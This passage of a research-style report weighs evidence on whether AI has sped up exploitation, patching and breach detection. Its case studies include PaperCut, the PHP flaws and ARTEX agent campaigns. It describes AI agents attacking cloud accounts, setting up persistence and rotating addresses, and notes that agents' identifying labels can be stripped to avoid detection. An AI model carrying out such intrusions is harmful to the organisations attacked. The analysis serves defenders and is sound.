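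The two firms describe AI's role differently. According to GreyNoise, the attacker used hundreds of AI agents to break into the servers. Blackpoint Cyber found that ordinary scripts did the mass processing, with up to 200 targets at once and as many as 100 rounds of retries. In its account, AI was used between runs to find out why attacks had failed and change the code. One summary sorted 291 failures by cause, including 161 in which the exploit ran but its output never appeared and 60 in which the attacker could run commands but not create an administrator account. The next round could then deal with each group separately. When a new attack method made every target compete for the same network port, the problem was diagnosed and each target was given its own port.

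The human operator interrupted scans, answered at least one request for permission to continue, and supplied a list of 28 countries to avoid. GreyNoise traced the list to earlier campaigns. The operator's control was loose, since 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on the list. Blackpoint Cyber concluded that the campaign was "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation".

Hitting 11 organisations in 26 seconds, the most striking figure, doesn't require AI. A script with a working exploit and a list of targets could do the same, and Arbaugh and his colleagues had already found in 2000 that automation set off mass break-ins. AI more likely saved time in the four hours before the first victim and in the repairs that followed.

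Even those four hours had a limited effect on the time to exploitation. The first break-in came roughly 100 hours after the notice, and the attacker didn't start working on the flaws until about hour 96. The median delay for CISA's catalogue has been between two and five days since 2022, so an analyst with only the dates would see nothing unusual about PaperCut.

AI seems to have brought the attacker's first break-in forward by about nine days at most, and perhaps by much less. The attacker later used a PaperCut exploit from Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made attack tools, so working code was public by 9 September, when Blackpoint Cyber published its findings. An attacker without AI could have used that code instead of building an exploit, which at RAND's median of 22 days would have delayed the first victim until around 22 September.

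### PHP

In the PHP case, AI found the flaws, but there is no evidence that the attackers used AI. The security firms Calif and Wiz found two flaws in the PHP language in August while working with an OpenAI project, and Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, credits an OpenAI model with the discovery. The firms agreed with PHP's maintainers to keep the flaws secret until patches were ready on 21 October.

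*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that somebody tried to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy machines on 17 October. On 20 October an anonymous user of the forum Hacker News leaked some of the details, and from about 2 a.m. the next day several more attackers tried exploits on the decoys. The patches came out twelve hours later. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it.

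The attempt on 17 October came before the public leak. Amazon's analysts suspected a criminal or state group because the traffic came through a commercial anonymity service, but they don't know how the attacker got the exploit. Someone who knew about the flaw may have passed it on, or the attacker may have found it independently, with or without AI. Independent discovery is plausible because three parties reported the flaw within six weeks. If AI tools helped several people find it at about the same time, AI shortened the time it stayed secret, even if the attacker didn't use AI. There is no public evidence showing which of these happened.

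The time to exploitation depends on whether that attempt counts as exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, reported that on 23 October experts were still saying that no attack had succeeded. Most of the published exploits worked only in laboratory conditions, because real servers place data at unpredictable addresses in memory, and the security firm Sophos had withdrawn a report of a successful attack. Five days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls. The time to exploitation is therefore −4 days if a failed attempt counts, and at most about a week after disclosure if the attack has to succeed.

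Attempts to exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure are not new. The makers of React, a toolkit for building websites, disclosed a serious flaw on 3 December 2025. Chinese groups were trying to exploit it within hours, according to Amazon's CJ Moses, whose summary doesn't mention AI.

### Google's two reports

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes the first known zero-day exploit that attackers built with AI. In November Google reported on a tool that turns patches into exploits. An AI-built zero-day would lower a mean time-to-exploit such as Mandiant's. The patch-based tool produces n-day attacks, which would shorten the delays after disclosure but could raise a mean that is already below zero.

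Neither report establishes whether AI makes exploitation faster. The zero-day is one of about 90 that Google counts in a year. The patch-reading tool shows that attackers want to work this way, but measuring its effect would require the dates of the patch, the exploit and the first attack for each flaw, along with comparable flaws attacked without the tool.

### Agents that try every door

In late September 2026, investigators began to see a different kind of campaign that relied on ARTEX, an open-source system in which AI agents carry out penetration tests, the simulated attacks that companies order on themselves to find weaknesses. Anyone can download ARTEX and use it against a company that never agreed to a test. Hundreds of modified copies exist, so "ARTEX attacks" could come from many unrelated people.

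*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that their firm, Wiz, linked with varying confidence to more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. AI agents tried stolen cloud keys, public sign-up pages, password resets and unprotected storage in parallel. Nearly every request came from a different home or office internet address, and the agents used more than 220 addresses against a single target. In one organisation, they used stolen credentials to read private code, then altered the automated build process to expose the company's other secrets.

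Attacks like this speed up what happens after a leaked key is first used, the stage that had the most room to get faster. *Criminals are using ARTEX AI agents to speed up cyberattacks, FBI warns* (Arntz, 2026) reports that some ARTEX intrusions have reached privileged access within three hours. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that tested fake credentials from an Amazon decoy within ten seconds. It then took 94 actions in under 13 minutes, including setting up scheduled jobs to keep its access and listing the account's storage and users.

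Investigators recognise these agents partly because they label their work. The agents in the Wiz campaign put "pentest" and a rising task number in the names of what they created. Amazon had even better evidence, as Moses reports that between 3 October and 5 November Amazon's decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents containing the agents' operating memory, which recorded the campaigns they were running.

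Other signs are weaker. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists fast decisions, quick changes to requests that fail, and immediate use of newly found credentials. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current name for AI.) Scripts also act fast and use new credentials at once, but they can only make the changes their author foresaw, so quick changes after a failure are stronger evidence of AI. Names are easy to remove or forge, as the thief who posed as an AI company's web crawler showed, so an attacker who takes a little care can use an agent without anyone noticing.

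Claims about how much an agent did on its own deserve the same caution. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign and said AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Critics quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* asked to see logs. One of them worked for GreyNoise, the company that documented the PaperCut attack less than a year later. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who had an AI agent pick targets, look for exploits and launch attacks without help. The same person also attacked by hand, and the confirmed damage came from the manual attacks.

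### A surge in the autumn

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre attributed the rise to automated tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. McCarthy and Ramati counted twenty newly disclosed incidents in the three weeks to 23 November, compared with nine in their previous report, and requests for their firm's emergency response team tripled.

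Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than 7 reports to about 52. The PHP flaws can't explain the increase, because the first known attempt to exploit them came on 17 October.

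The timing fits AI as a cause. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 came out at the end of August, and the ARTEX attacks began a few weeks later. But breach reports are dated by when a company told the regulator, which may be long after the break-in, and a single breach at a supplier can lead many of its customers to report. The security firms' counts depend on who calls them, and a firm that starts looking for AI attacks, and sells protection against them, will find more than it did before. These problems could account for some of the rise, though it would be odd for them to appear in several countries in the same two months. AI is the most likely explanation for a large part of the rise.

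The number of attacks rose, but none of these figures measures the time from exposure to attack. The UK centre found the methods faster, cheaper and more persistent, but otherwise not new.

### Reasons to doubt that AI is the cause

Most of the long decline in Mandiant's average time to exploitation came before AI agents could do this work, so it isn't evidence that AI caused the decline.

A second difficulty is that no source gives the share of all intrusions that involve AI. Wiz's twenty incidents are a count without a total. Even a careful survey of break-ins would measure the wrong thing, because investigators can recognise AI only when it leaves a trace:

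share with visible AI = share that used AI × chance that AI use leaves a recognisable trace

Suppose investigators find traces of AI agents in 3% of a year's intrusions. If half of the intrusions that use AI leave traces, AI was used in 6% of all intrusions. If only one in twenty does, it was used in 60%. Nobody knows how often AI use leaves traces, and the rate is probably very different for a careless criminal with a copy of ARTEX than for a state spy.

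By mid-2026 VulnCheck knew of attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws found by AI, or 1.3%. Garrity calculated almost the same rate, 1.4%, for flaws in general, so attackers seem to treat AI-found flaws much like any others. The comparison is rough because Garrity's ratio includes attacks on old flaws, while AI-found flaws are mostly recent and some attacks on them are still to come. With so few cases, the underlying rate could also be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

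The BeyondTrust flaw is the best-known exception to the reassuring picture. AI found it, and attackers were using it within four days of disclosure. This shows that AI can find flaws that attackers badly want, but it is weak evidence that AI makes attackers faster. The attackers may not have used AI, and four days is about the usual delay for the flaws that CISA lists quickly. The 14 cases are evidence only about flaws that AI finds, not about attackers using AI to exploit flaws.

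### Why the catalogues show so little

There has been no measurable change in the first days after disclosure, although the delays recorded in the catalogues should be shrinking if attackers can build exploits in hours. There are three plausible explanations.

Attackers may have made little use of AI for this until recently. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reports that, as late as September, the company's analysts saw only the more advanced groups beginning to move from asking models questions to letting agents act. The latest figures from VulnCheck stop in June, those of Lbath and colleagues in about July, and Google's in August, so none of them covers the autumn surge.

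Attackers may also be using AI in ways that don't show up in a catalogue of flaws. The PaperCut campaign hit 395 organisations, but it can add no more than two flaws to any list, the same number as if the attacker had broken into only one school. Attacks with stolen credentials add none, since there is no flaw to list. This explanation fits the documented cases best, because in most of them AI changed how many targets one person could handle or how far an intruder got.

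The remaining possibility, that defenders have kept pace, could explain why damage stays low, but it is a poor explanation for a flat time to first attack. Defences did stop some of these attacks, as when Cloudflare's filter blocked the PaperCut attacker at one target, and the UK centre thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. But better defence would mainly reduce successful break-ins. It would not delay the first attempt on a decoy machine, which is vulnerable, or looks vulnerable, on purpose.

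Three kinds of observation would help to tell these explanations apart.

| What to observe | If AI use is still rare | If catalogues miss it | If defenders keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from patch to first attempt on decoys that run all year | No change | Little change, or a fall | Falls |
| Organisations broken into per exploited flaw | No change | Rises | Little change, though attempts rise |
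| Agents' notes and memory on attackers' servers | Rare | Common | Common |

The number of victims per flaw would be the most useful measure because it would separate the second explanation from the other two, but catalogues of flaws don't include victim counts. Investigators can learn more about how the work was done from servers that attackers leave open, though attackers that careless are unlikely to be typical.

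The figures for the second half of 2026, which includes the autumn, will be a first test of whether AI is making first attacks come sooner. If it is, the number of new flaws that reach VulnCheck's list within 31 days should rise well above the usual 200 or so, with n-days making up most of the increase. If the number stays near 200 while breach reports keep climbing, AI is mainly helping attackers hit more organisations.

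## How fast flaws are found, fixed and patched

The third step in the argument about AI is that defenders have not sped up as much as attackers. Software defenders have to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes. AI has made finding flaws much faster. Some vendors now release many more fixes, but the typical time to fix a reported flaw has hardly changed. The best figures on installation date from before the surge in AI-found flaws, and they were already getting worse.

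### Finding flaws

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count nearly quadrupled, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

Publishing a flaw is not quite the same as finding one, and some of the growth in CVE records comes from more thorough record-keeping. Two thirds of the growth came from six of the organisations that issue the records. Garrity notes that one of them, VulnCheck, deliberately expanded its issuing in the first half of the year. But the count rose for every type of flaw and at about two thirds of the largest issuers, so better record-keeping can't explain most of the growth.

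AI's share of the rise is uncertain. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records, about 2.6%, list an AI system as the finder, but most records don't list any tool. There is stronger indirect evidence. Vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records about their own products as a year earlier, whereas the number never grew more than 1.3-fold in a year between 2019 and 2025. Records from outside parties grew only 1.6-fold. Vendors already had their own source code, so Lbath and colleagues infer that vendors have gained most from AI so far. Epoch AI, which counted only flaws from 21 major organisations to avoid unreliable records, also thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the rise.

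From July to October 2026, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, depending on the kind of software. Experts and automated testing tools had examined some of that code for years without finding them. However, most of the increase followed the general rise in recorded flaws, and outside the Linux kernel the age of a flaw is known for only 2 to 3% of records.

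Finding flaws has also become easier for newcomers. The 2026 records list 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or teams with no earlier credit. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. Attackers can presumably find flaws more easily too, so an unfixed flaw is less likely to stay secret.

### Fixing them

The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings on to vendors, gives each vendor 120 days to fix a flaw and publishes the dates of the report and the release. In a sample of 1,417 of its notices, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter is 148 days, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

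Medians so close to 120 days may reflect the deadline more than how fast vendors can work. A vendor that could finish in two weeks has little reason to hurry, and many vendors release fixes on a schedule, as Microsoft does with its monthly updates. The medians also cover only flaws that vendors have fixed, so they don't change if a vendor fixes 100 flaws at its usual speed and leaves another 200 waiting.

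Google has become somewhat faster at fixing flaws in its Chrome browser. The median time to fix flaws reported by outsiders was 50 days in 2020–23, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that credited an AI system with finding the flaw, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may describe more serious flaws or demonstrate them more clearly, so the difference is not evidence that AI sped up the fixing itself.

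Whether a flaw gets fixed at all seems to depend on which channel the report comes through. Lbath and colleagues compared nine streams of reports, three of which (OSS-Fuzz, Project Zero and syzbot) were running before language models could find flaws.

| Programme | How reports reach the code's owner | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Through the owner's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% |
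| Project Zero | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after outside review | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

The programmes' reports differ in severity, accuracy and age, so how they are sent can't explain the whole gap. Many of the bulk reports were recent, and maintainers had had little time to act on them. But only 26% of the reports from syzbot, an automatic tester of the Linux kernel, were fixed after 90 days. Maintainers were already leaving most bulk reports unfixed before AI, and AI makes such reports much easier to produce.

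The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of two bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, to such backlogs. One was for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

### Counting Anthropic's fixes

Anthropic has sent more AI-found flaws to outside maintainers than any other programme in the table, but published counts of the fixes differ by about a factor of three. Maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws by 2 November, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives only 217 fixes for the same date, also based on Anthropic's pages.

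The 629 is the better figure for how many flaws maintainers have patched. It is Anthropic's total of reported flaws that it knows were later patched. The 217 is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which is probably behind because it keeps a flaw's details hidden until the disclosure period ends. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, although a record doesn't prove that a flaw was fixed.

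VulnCheck also divides its 217 by all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings, which gives 0.6%. Most of those findings are unchecked candidates that no maintainer has seen. Maintainers patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported.

That share is still low, and only partly because some flaws were reported recently. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a mailing list for open-source security, reports that the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches in May. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, maintainers would have fixed only about 39% of those flaws in more than five months. This calculation is rough because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

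Many flaws also wait before they are reported to a maintainer. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports that had gone through this review. Some of the other 4,100 or so will be duplicates, but Anthropic says it is holding back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them.

Sending reports without a human check shifts the checking to maintainers. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service, and confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

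### What Project Glasswing changed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave twelve launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. IBM joined in May and roughly 150 other organisations joined in June. Companies under Chinese control could not join because Anthropic had already barred them from all its models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses that exclusion to estimate the effect of access, comparing the twelve partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026.

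The method compares growth rates. If N is the number of flaws that a firm disclosed in a month, the model is:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

"Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft disclosing more flaws than a small router maker. The month effect accounts for anything that raised every firm's numbers at once. β is then the extra growth at firms with access.

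Mosk estimates that access more than doubled disclosures (β = 0.784, and e^0.784 ≈ 2.2), adding about 36 a month for the average Glasswing firm. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the increase was not limited to trivial flaws. The effect disappeared when Mosk ran the analysis as if the project had started a year earlier, as it should if access caused the increase.

The Chinese firms are a doubtful comparison because most are much smaller and they disclose under different rules. Against 26 large firms outside China, β falls to 0.339, which corresponds to an increase of about 40%. That comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June.

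A bigger difficulty is that the firms' own staff account for only about a third of the rise. Flaws credited to them rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is strong evidence that Mythos Preview helped. But reports from outsiders, who had no access to the model, roughly tripled, and most came from people with no credits in 2024. If those newcomers were using publicly available AI tools on the most popular products, part of what Mosk measures is the effect of AI in general. Established outside researchers moved to other companies' products. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere.

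The extra flaws do not seem to have slowed vendors down. Mosk again used the Zero Day Initiative's dates, this time for 658 flaws reported between October 2025 and June 2026. Glasswing firms' fix times fell somewhat relative to other vendors', but the estimate is imprecise and fits anything from a halving to a 13% increase. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to package these firms' fixes for their own users. Attackers exploited no more of the firms' flaws than before.

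Like the Zero Day Initiative's medians, these results leave out flaws that are still waiting for a fix. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 severe flaws within a month of the launch, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 would take about 21 months. Some of the 10,000 will never need a public record, but figures on fix times would not include a backlog of this size.

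### Shorter deadlines for vendors

From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw and 45 days to fix any other flaw before it publishes the details, down from 90 days. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the deadlines are shorter because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and the company already sees more such rediscoveries.

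Few vendors have worked at that pace. Before Glasswing, vendors fixed only about a third of the flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative within 90 days of the report. They may speed up under a shorter deadline, since they seem to have worked to the old one. If they don't, more flaws will become public without a patch, and attackers will be able to use them before users can respond. Anthropic tries to limit that risk by supplying a patch or workaround with its reports where possible, and it will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update.

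### Installing the patch

The best data on patch installation come from the telecoms company Verizon, whose yearly report on data breaches covered more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. They fully patched 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% the year before, CyberScoop reports. The median time to fully patch a flaw after detecting it rose from 32 days to 43.

The 26% completion rate and the 43-day median probably describe different sets of flaws. If organisations finished patching only 26% of the flaws, more than half have no completion date, so there is no way to calculate a median for all of them. The 43 days may cover only the flaws that organisations finished patching, in which case the typical catalogued flaw was still open on some machine.

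The data on the slowdown predate the surge in AI-found flaws, so those flaws did not cause it, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out. Organisations had more to patch. They fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30% more than in 2024, but the number of instances rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million, according to Security Point Break (2026). *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) repeats Verizon's comparison of the situation to a treadmill that is speeding up. Abbasi works for Qualys, which supplied the patching records and sells tools for managing flaws.

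The doubling of CVE records in 2026 has probably increased administrators' patching work, but not doubled it, because one browser update can fix a hundred flaws as easily as ten. The increase is greatest where each flaw needs its own update, as with many small open-source components.

One response is to patch fewer flaws urgently. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets patching deadlines for US federal civilian agencies according to risk. The shortest deadline is three days. It applies when the affected machine is exposed to the internet, attackers are already using the flaw, they can automate the attack, and the attack gives them full control. In these cases agencies must also check whether somebody has already broken in, CyberScoop reports. The check is needed because many attacks begin before an agency could have installed a patch.

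According to Paubox, only 1% of flaws at one large agency CISA examined fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Three days is a fourteenth of the median in Verizon's data. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines, so there are no results yet.

Automatic updates don't depend on administrators or users to install them. In a 2015 study of 8.4 million machines that Lbath and colleagues cite, updates that installed silently reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for updates that users had to install themselves. The two-week gain is useful, but 27 days is still much longer than the 12 hours GLM-5.3 took for its fastest attack on Firefox.

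### Why AI helps least with installation

A model can search for flaws in thousands of programs at once, without anyone's permission, and can often check its own results, because an input that crashes a program shows that something is wrong. It can also write a patch quickly, but someone has to check that the patch removes the cause and breaks nothing else. People get this wrong too, and about 7% of the 4,080 security fixes in a 2017 study failed to remove the flaw completely. Results for AI-written patches are mixed. Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from one programme, while in a benchmark a language model working alone introduced new flaws.

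Writing the patch is usually a small part of the total delay. Suppose a vendor takes 100 days to release a patch after a flaw is reported. It spends five of those days writing the patch and the rest checking the report, testing and waiting for the next scheduled release. A customer then takes 43 days to install the patch. If AI cuts the five days to an hour, the total falls from 143 days to about 138. If the customer instead turns on automatic updates and has the patch in ten days, the total falls to 110.

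Most flaws already have a fix when they become public, so writing fixes faster mainly shortens the period in which a flaw is secret. That reduces the chance that somebody else finds the flaw before the fix is released, but the response time after disclosure still depends on how soon users install the fix.

Installation is slow partly because updates can break things. When a tool automatically proposed security updates to software projects, developers accepted 65% of them, and 3% broke the build. Even a 3% risk is large for a company that installs hundreds of updates a month, so companies test patches first. They may also have to restart the machine, which is difficult if it runs a factory or a hospital ward. In companies, a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. AI agents could do much of the testing and find forgotten machines, but they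 can't make it safe to restart a machine that somebody is using.

Some devices have no patch to install. Routers and firewalls often stay in use long after their makers stop supporting them. In 2026 CISA issued a separate directive, BOD 26-02, about such equipment at the edge of agencies' networks. AI can find flaws in an old router as easily as in a new one, but owners of unsupported routers can protect themselves only by replacing them or cutting them off from the internet.

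## How fast intrusions are detected and victims told

When a patch comes too late, or an intruder logs in with a stolen password, the damage depends on how quickly the organisation responds. Detection time, which security firms call dwell time, runs from the start of the break-in until the organisation learns of it. Containment lasts from then until the intruder has lost access. Notification runs from the day the organisation learns of the breach until it tells the regulator and the people whose data the intruder took. For those people the theft is a new exposure, and they can do little about it until somebody warns them.

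Detection is far faster than it was ten years ago, but it slowed slightly in the latest figures. There is little evidence so far that AI has sped it up.

### Dwell time

The best-known figures come from the break-ins that Mandiant investigates. The median dwell time was 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek. Google Cloud gives the medians for the early 2020s, *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives the median for 2024, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives the median for 2025.

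| Period | Median dwell time | Victims who found the intruder themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 146 days | – |
| Period before October 2020 | 24 days | – |
| October 2020 to December 2021 | 21 days | – |
| 2022 | 16 days | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 52% |

Help Net Security reports that in 2025, victims who found the intruder themselves did so after about 9 days, while those told by outsiders learned after 25. In 2024, according to Kutscher, victims learned after 26 days when an outside body warned them and after 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, as ransomware gangs do. Help Net Security gives 11 days for outsiders in 2024, which would mean a sharp slowdown in 2025, but that figure probably combines Kutscher's two. If the 25 days leaves out the attackers' own announcements, outside warnings took about as long in both years.

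A shorter dwell time doesn't have to mean better detection, because attackers can end it too:

dwell time = time until the defender notices or the attacker announces the attack, whichever comes first

Suppose a company's staff would notice an intruder on day 12. They would catch a ransomware gang that needs 20 days to prepare its attack. If AI cuts that preparation to 4 days, the company learns of the intrusion from a ransom note on day 4, so dwell time falls by two thirds even though the company is worse off.

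Ransomware accounted for 23% of Mandiant's cases in 2023, up from 18% in 2022. According to the company's press release, carried by Medianet (2024), this probably drove the fall in median dwell time from 16 days to 10. But the increase can't easily explain the whole fall. Even if every ransomware case came to light within ten days, the larger share would only move the overall median from the 39th percentile of the remaining cases to the 35th. For that shift alone to cut the median from 16 days to 10, only about 4% of the remaining cases could have had dwell times between 10 and 16 days, which seems too few. Either ransomware gangs also became faster, or defenders found other intruders sooner.

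The rise in dwell time in 2025 looks like the same effect in reverse. Ransomware fell to 13% of investigations, while Mandiant saw many cases of espionage and of North Koreans who get remote jobs under false identities. Spies and these workers both try to stay hidden, and both kinds of intrusion had a median dwell time of 122 days.

Other firms' figures differ because they have different customers. Sophos (2025) reports a median detection time of 7 days in 2024 for victims who called in the firm after an attack. For customers whose systems it monitors continuously, the median was 3 days for ransomware and 1 day for everything else. Unit 42's median fell from 13 days to 7 in 2024, according to Black Hat MEA's *Detection at dusk* (2025), while Mandiant's rose by a day.

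Even the lower figures leave attackers plenty of time. Google Cloud says Mandiant's red teams, which attack clients by agreement to test their defences, take five to seven days on average to reach their goal. Some criminals who used ARTEX agents in autumn 2026 gained privileged access within three hours. A defender who takes nine days to notice an intrusion would have to detect it about 70 times faster to catch them by then.

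### The 22-second hand-off

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group, which steals data or installs ransomware. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes the change to closer cooperation between the groups. The first group used to sell access on criminal forums, but now it often installs its partner's malware during the original infection. An ordinary script can do that, so the faster hand-off is poor evidence that AI was involved. Mandiant also doesn't regard 2025 as a year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

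A defender may have longer than 22 seconds to respond, because that interval ends when the second group gets access, and the group may not use it immediately. In one case that Help Net Security describes, the second group became active about 70 minutes after the infection, then destroyed backups and installed ransomware. The hand-off pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022.

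Minor alerts now matter more. After malware got in through a fake browser update, a company used to have a working day before a second, more dangerous group arrived. Now that group's tools may be installed before an analyst has opened the alert, so Mandiant advises treating such alerts as urgent. This adds to analysts' work, which is one reason companies want AI to help with it.

### Whether companies with AI respond faster

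The most-quoted evidence that AI speeds up the response to breaches comes from the annual data breach reports that IBM publishes with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). They took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 to contain it, or 247 in all (SecureWorld, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026).

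IBM's 183 days and Mandiant's 14 measure roughly the same period, but IBM reports a mean and Mandiant a median. IBM also relies on interviews, and 45% of its 2026 breaches came from human error or IT failures. A mistake such as leaving a customer database open to the web doesn't set off an alarm.

The total of 247 days was six more than in the previous edition and the first rise since 2021. IBM studies different organisations each year and doesn't select them at random, so a rise this small doesn't need an explanation. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, does offer a possible one, suggesting that complex attacks, including AI-driven ones, take longer to investigate.

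The gap between organisations with and without AI is much larger. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives these averages:

| Use of AI and automation in security | Share of organisations | Days to identify | Days to contain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive | 32% | 153 | 51 | 204 |
| Limited | 40% | 183 | 60 | 243 |
| None | 28% | 212 | 72 | 284 |

Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, put the gap between the top and bottom rows at 80 days in 2025 and about 65 in 2026. IBM, which sells security tools, attributes the gap to AI. Its *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) credits AI and automation with "delivering an average savings of USD 1.93 million per breach".

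Comparing organisations that use AI tools with those that don't can't show whether AI helps them deal with breaches faster, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. Suppose 100 well-staffed companies take 180 days to deal with a breach and 100 badly staffed ones take 300, and AI makes no difference to either. If 80 of the well-staffed companies and 20 of the others use AI, the users average 204 days and the rest 276, a 72-day gap that comes entirely from staffing.

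Staffing seems to matter in IBM's data. In 2025, breaches cost $1.57 million less at organisations with little or no shortage of security skills than at those with a severe one. That gap is nearly as large as the $1.9 million between extensive users of AI and non-users. IBM acknowledges that omitted variables might explain some results and that its sample probably favours organisations with mature security programmes. Its AI comparison is based on "AI and automation", which includes ordinary scripts as well as language models.

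The trend over time gives another reason for doubt. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, extensive use rose from 31% to 32% of organisations and non-use fell from 33% to 28%. If AI caused the whole gap in the table, that shift would have cut the average by two or three days, but the average fell by 17. In 2026 extensive use reached 36%, according to a vendor quoted in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026), and the average rose. AI tools may well save time, but something else must explain most of the year-to-year change.

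### AI that reads alerts

Large organisations have teams of analysts who triage security alerts, closing the harmless ones and passing the rest on for investigation. Analysts may face tens of thousands of alerts a day, nearly all harmless, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026).

Language models are fast enough to help triage security alerts. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) reports that existing systems take three to five seconds per alert, which it describes as too slow for real-time use. But at four seconds per alert, a single model running continuously would process 21,600 alerts a day, and a company can run several at once. Accuracy is the harder problem, because a wrongly closed alert may never be reviewed again.

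The largest deployment with published results is Microsoft's. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that investigates security incidents for tens of thousands of customers and looks for malicious activity that other tools missed. Over 120 days, customers who gave feedback judged 80.1% of its alerts correct. The agent produced new alerts for about 15% of the incidents it investigated, which is useful evidence that it finds things other tools overlook. But these figures don't count the attacks that the agent also missed, and Freitas and Gharib, who work for Microsoft, don't report how much sooner customers found intruders. Microsoft has enough customers to measure this by switching the agent on for a random half of them first.

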